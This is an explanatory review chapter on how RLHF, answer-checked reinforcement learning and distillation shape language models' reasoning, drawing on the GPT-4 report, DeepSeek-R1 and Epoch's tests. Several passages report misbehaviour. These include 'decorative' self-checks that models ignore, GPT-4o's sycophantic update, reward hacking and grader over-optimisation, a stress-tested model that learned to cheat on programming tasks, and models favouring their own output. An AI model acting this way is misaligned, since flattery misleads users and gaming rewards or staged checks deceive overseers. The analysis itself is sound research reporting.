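The test with changed earlier steps matters because a checking step has little effect on the answer when everything before it is right. Suppose changing a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.900 to 0.896 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.120 to 0.116 when they have been changed. The score is then 0.004. Zhao, Sun and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, about 35% of steps were decorative in Kimi-K2.6, a very large model, and nearly 60% in the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B.

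Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one kind of test, the researchers corrupted the earlier reasoning and left a correct check in place. The model sometimes ignored the check and gave the wrong answer that followed from the corrupted steps. A person reading the solution would have thought the model had verified its work. *AhaPro* (2026), which uses picture puzzles to test such checks, therefore treats the written reasoning as model output, not as a reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

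Zhao, Sun and colleagues partly changed this by altering the model's internal activity. They compared its activity on steps that affected the answer with its activity on steps that did not, and added the difference while the model processed a check it had been ignoring. At best, this corrected about half of the wrong answers. In those cases, the model had failed to use a check that already contained what it needed.

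## Evidence from released models and developers' reports

Most experiments described so far used models with fewer than 35 billion parameters and changed one or two things at a time. Released models are often much larger, and developers train them for longer on a wider range of problems. Reports on these models can show whether an effect from a small experiment also appears at full scale. It is hard to tell from them what caused the effect, because developers usually change the prompts, the worked solutions and the rewards all at once. Developers also choose which results to publish.

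### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports scores on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams for GPT-4 before and after RLHF. The pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining.

Scores on individual exams rose or fell by as much as 13 points, but many of these exams have only 25 to 60 questions, so chance could explain much of the change. The results for the six mathematics and statistics exams were as follows.

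| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Statistics | 40 | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| AMC 10 | 25 | 28.0% | 24.0% |
| AMC 12 | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% |

These percentages work out at 142 right answers out of 233 before RLHF and 142 after it.

The prompts contained sample questions with explained answers, so the base model could pick up the format without being trained to follow instructions. The comparison is therefore a fair test of what the model could already do, but it leaves out much of what RLHF is for. The examples may also have already drawn out whatever RLHF would have, which could explain why GPT-4 gained nothing in mathematics while preference training improved Yin and colleagues' small Qwen model.

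GPT-4's RLHF training also used more than human comparisons. On safety-related prompts, part of the reward came from GPT-4 itself, which classified answers using a rubric that people had written. OpenAI withheld most other details of the training, so outsiders can't tell how many of the human labels concerned mathematics.

RLHF did help on TruthfulQA, a test that offers popular misconceptions as wrong answers. The base model scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5, while the RLHF version scored much higher. Presumably the base model already knew many of the facts, and RLHF made it less likely to repeat a common saying instead. However, OpenAI didn't check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.

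Post-training also made GPT-4 less well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.7 are right. The base model came close to this on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but the post-trained model was clearly worse. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* doesn't explain the change, but the formula for RLHF's best model shows one way this could happen. Suppose the model gives one option a probability of 0.7, and the reward model scores that option 1 point above the others. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds by 7.4, which raises the probability to about 0.95. If the option is still right only 70% of the time, the model has become overconfident. This makes it harder to decide which answers to recheck. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's prompt to think again, for example, helped most when the model had been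 uncertain.

### Answer checks at full scale

The best-known run with answer checks alone comes from Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*. They trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning with GRPO, without SFT first. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. The researchers used fixed rules to reward right answers, programs that passed their tests, and the use of a set layout that separated the reasoning from the answer.

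The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 over 10,400 updates, each based on 512 answers. A majority vote over 16 answers scored 86.7%. On MATH, accuracy on the easier problems soon levelled off at 90% to 95%, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

This stage used no human preference labels or worked solutions, but the base model may have learned a good deal about reasoning beforehand. Guo and colleagues found that some web pages in the pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and think the base model had been trained on a significant amount of written reasoning. They therefore ran a similar experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6%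 for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Answer checks can evidently produce large gains in a model that was never trained on a reasoning model's traces, although Qwen2-Math had been trained on other mathematical text.

DeepSeek's first attempts, with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, had failed. The models started to repeat themselves as their answers got longer, and their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully. Guo and colleagues conclude that this kind of training needs a large model. But Qwen2-Math-7B was no larger than the models that failed, so its mathematical pretraining probably mattered too, as it did in Rahman and colleagues' experiments.

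R1-Zero is also the source of the "aha moments" discussed in the previous section. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common during training, and "wait" spiked after about 8,000 updates. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the model developed reflection and self-verification by itself. The word counts are weak evidence for that, because the list includes "but" and "however", and the answers grew much longer. The team also doubled the length limit after 8,200 updates, close to the point where "wait" spiked.

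### What each later stage of R1 changed

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was poor at general writing. Guo and colleagues therefore built the released model, R1, in four stages, starting again from the base model.

The first stage was SFT on thousands of worked solutions, which began as correct answers from R1-Zero. Annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. The aim was mostly to please users, who tend to find first-person reasoning more engaging. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this style "may elicit unwarranted trust from users".

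The second stage used reinforcement learning with answer checks and a small reward for keeping to one language. In the third, the team went back to the base model and trained it by SFT on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning solutions, mostly from the second-stage model and kept only if their answers were right. The rest covered writing, factual questions and other tasks. The fourth stage was 1,700 more updates of reinforcement learning. The team used answer checks throughout this stage and added a preference reward only for the last 400 updates.

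The table shows percentage scores after each stage. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 50.0 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Stage 1: first SFT | 59.0 | 57.5 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Stage 2: answer checks | 74.0 | 63.5 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
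| Stage 3: SFT from the base model | 78.1 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Stage 4: answer checks, then preferences too | 79.8 | 65.9 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

In DeepSeek's training of R1, answer checks in the second stage raised the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition by 15 points and hardly affected instruction following. The final stage, which introduced preferences, raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points but the AIME score by only 1.7, or about half a problem on a 30-problem exam.

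The table can't show how much the preference reward contributed by itself, because the final stage also included answer checks and new prompts. R1's rating on Codeforces, a programming competition site, rose from 1,746 to 2,029 in the same stage, and the answer checks are the more likely reason.

In the third stage, a base model trained only to imitate worked solutions reached 78.1% on AIME, as high as R1-Zero after 10,400 updates of reinforcement learning. This shows that imitation can pass on almost everything that reinforcement learning achieved. It doesn't show that imitation could have replaced reinforcement learning, which had produced the solutions the model imitated.

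Making the model pleasant to use may have lowered its scores on some tests. R1-Zero still did better than R1 on GPQA-Diamond, and it scored 88.1% to R1's 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad. In a separate test on a smaller model, the reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered programming scores. Guo and colleagues kept the reward because people prefer readable reasoning.

### Where R1's preference labels came from

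R1's preference labels for helpfulness came from the company's chat model, DeepSeek-V3, which compared 66,000 pairs of answers. It judged each pair four times, with the order randomised, and the team kept only pairs with a clear winner. The team also kept the winning and losing answers similar in length across the dataset, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones. A separate reward model for safety learned from answers labelled safe or unsafe.

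The team did not apply the helpfulness reward to reasoning. None of the 66,000 pairs contained answers to reasoning questions, and during training the reward model scored only the final summary that users read, not the reasoning before it. Fixed rules still determined the rewards for mathematics, programming and logic problems.

Even so, training too long on the preference reward caused problems. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured the same over-optimisation in small models, and Guo and colleagues stopped after 400 updates to avoid it.

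AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge, so part of R1's 25-point gain could come from learning what such judges rate highly. People seem to have liked R1's answers too. A week after its release, R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena with OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model, in a ranking based on human votes and adjusted for length, formatting and other aspects of style. These votes still measure approval, because voters usually had no answer key.

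### The abandoned process reward model

DeepSeek also tried process supervision for R1 and gave it up. Guo and colleagues explain that a single step is hard to define outside neatly structured problems. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, because labels from models may be unreliable and labels from people are too expensive to collect at scale. The researchers also consider reward hacking inevitable once a trained model grades the steps, and retraining that model would have complicated the process.

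The DeepSeek-R1 team still thinks a process reward model (PRM) is good at ranking finished answers, as Lightman and colleagues had used one, but in R1's training the benefit didn't justify the extra computation. The team published no scores from these attempts and cautions that their failure doesn't prove the approach can't work. It also left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it had no reliable way to check them. Later in 2025, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek took on proofs and returned to using trained graders.

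### Imitation against reinforcement learning in a smaller model

Guo and colleagues then compared two ways to improve Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning with answer checks for more than 10,000 updates, and another by distillation, in this case SFT on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
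|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Distillation gave the best results on every test. DeepSeek also needed only about 5,000 GPU-hours to create the examples, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. Even a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME after distillation, three times GPT-4o's score at the time.

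The comparison favours distillation in one respect, because the examples came from a model about twenty times the size that first had to be trained with reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues accept this, and expect that going beyond what existing models can do will still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The experiment also didn't test distilling the small model first and then training it with reinforcement learning, the order that worked best in several of the experiments on worked solutions.

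Guo and colleagues conclude that better reasoning depends mainly on hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation, rather than large-scale human annotation. Their results support this for problems with checkable answers. For writing and other open-ended tasks, they had no reward reliable enough for longer training, so they used human annotation to create examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred updates.

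### Training recipes since R1

Lambert explains in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, another chapter of his textbook, that reasoning models still use a great deal of RLHF, but developers now use far more RLVR and arrange the stages differently. In 2024, the recipe in *Tülu 3* put SFT first, preference training second and RLVR last. R1's developers moved preference training to the end, as Chang and colleagues later did, and Mellum2's developers left it out.

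Lambert lists 26 notable reports on reasoning models from 2025, and their recipes vary widely. Mistral AI trained Magistral with reinforcement learning alone. K2-V2, a model with 70 billion parameters, learned to reason at three levels of effort through SFT alone. OpenThoughts released 1.2 million training examples distilled from an Alibaba reasoning model. No single combination of signals seems necessary for a working reasoning model. The recipes can't be ranked from their published scores, though, because the base models and the amounts of computation differ so much.

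Early RLHF made answers longer for only marginal gains in ratings, according to Lambert, whereas in models trained heavily with RLVR, longer answers are associated with much better results. This is true on average, but Kang and colleagues found that many of the extra tokens add little.

Outsiders can properly study the effect of each signal only if they have a model's training data and its checkpoints, the versions saved during training. Of the 26 reports, 24 came with a downloadable model, but only ten came with all or most of the training data. Lambert considers Olmo 3 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the most thoroughly documented of them. Its developers released data and checkpoints for every stage, so anyone with enough computing power can run a controlled experiment by repeating one stage with a different signal and leaving the rest unchanged.

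### Users' ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and published an explanation in early May.

By OpenAI's account, the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the new reward weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and users in a trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

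This is the clearest case of approval misleading the training of a widely used product. Users' ratings helped to produce the behaviour, and their approval in the trial then made the update look like an improvement. But OpenAI had made several changes at once, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, so it could only give its best assessment of the cause. The episode concerned flattery and bad advice, and it isn't evidence that users' ratings made GPT-4o worse at mathematics.

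### From chat to agentic tasks

The good behaviour a model learns from preference training can also fail to carry over to situations the training didn't cover. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a stress test in which they gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on such tasks. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways too. Ordinary RLHF with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but some of the misbehaviour remained in agentic tasks, where a model acts through tools over many steps. Using more varied prompts in RLHF reduced the problem, so the narrow range of situations was at least partly the cause.

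By contrast, preference training on Yin and colleagues' chat prompts improved performance in mathematics, which the prompts hardly covered. The two results are compatible, because preference training may draw out a general habit, such as finishing a careful answer, in many kinds of task, even though good conduct in conversation doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. A developer who measures only chat behaviour could miss a difference between a model's conduct in chat and its conduct in other tasks.

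### Current models on real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In its October results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting about 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade. RLVR has the same limitation, so a model's benchmark scores may be a poor guide to its performance on tasks that neither its developer nor its testers can check automatically.

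A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

In research tasks, Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These models are among the strongest available and can solve extremely hard problems, but they failed at checking. Kumar and colleagues had seen something similar on a small scale, when ordinary reinforcement learning improved a model's first answer but didn't teach it to improve on that answer. Hong tested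 only finished models, though, so the results can't show whether this kind of training caused the failures.

A model's preference for its own output also matters for training, since developers who use a language model as the judge, as DeepSeek did for R1, may reward answers that resemble the judge's own. More careful human raters wouldn't fix this, because the labels don't come from people.

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes a related weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra. He writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is his impression, drawn partly from other users' reactions, and he didn't measure it. If he is right, an automatic grader can teach a model to please the grader, much as a hurried human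 rater can. Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company has more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

Outsiders can't trace such behaviour to a particular training signal without knowing the training mix. DeepSeek published the number of updates in R1's preference stage and the source of the labels. In its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credited the model to years of research and large bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. "Reinforcement learning" could mean training on preferences, checked answers or tool use, so the description doesn't show how much each contributed to Astra's 98% score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.
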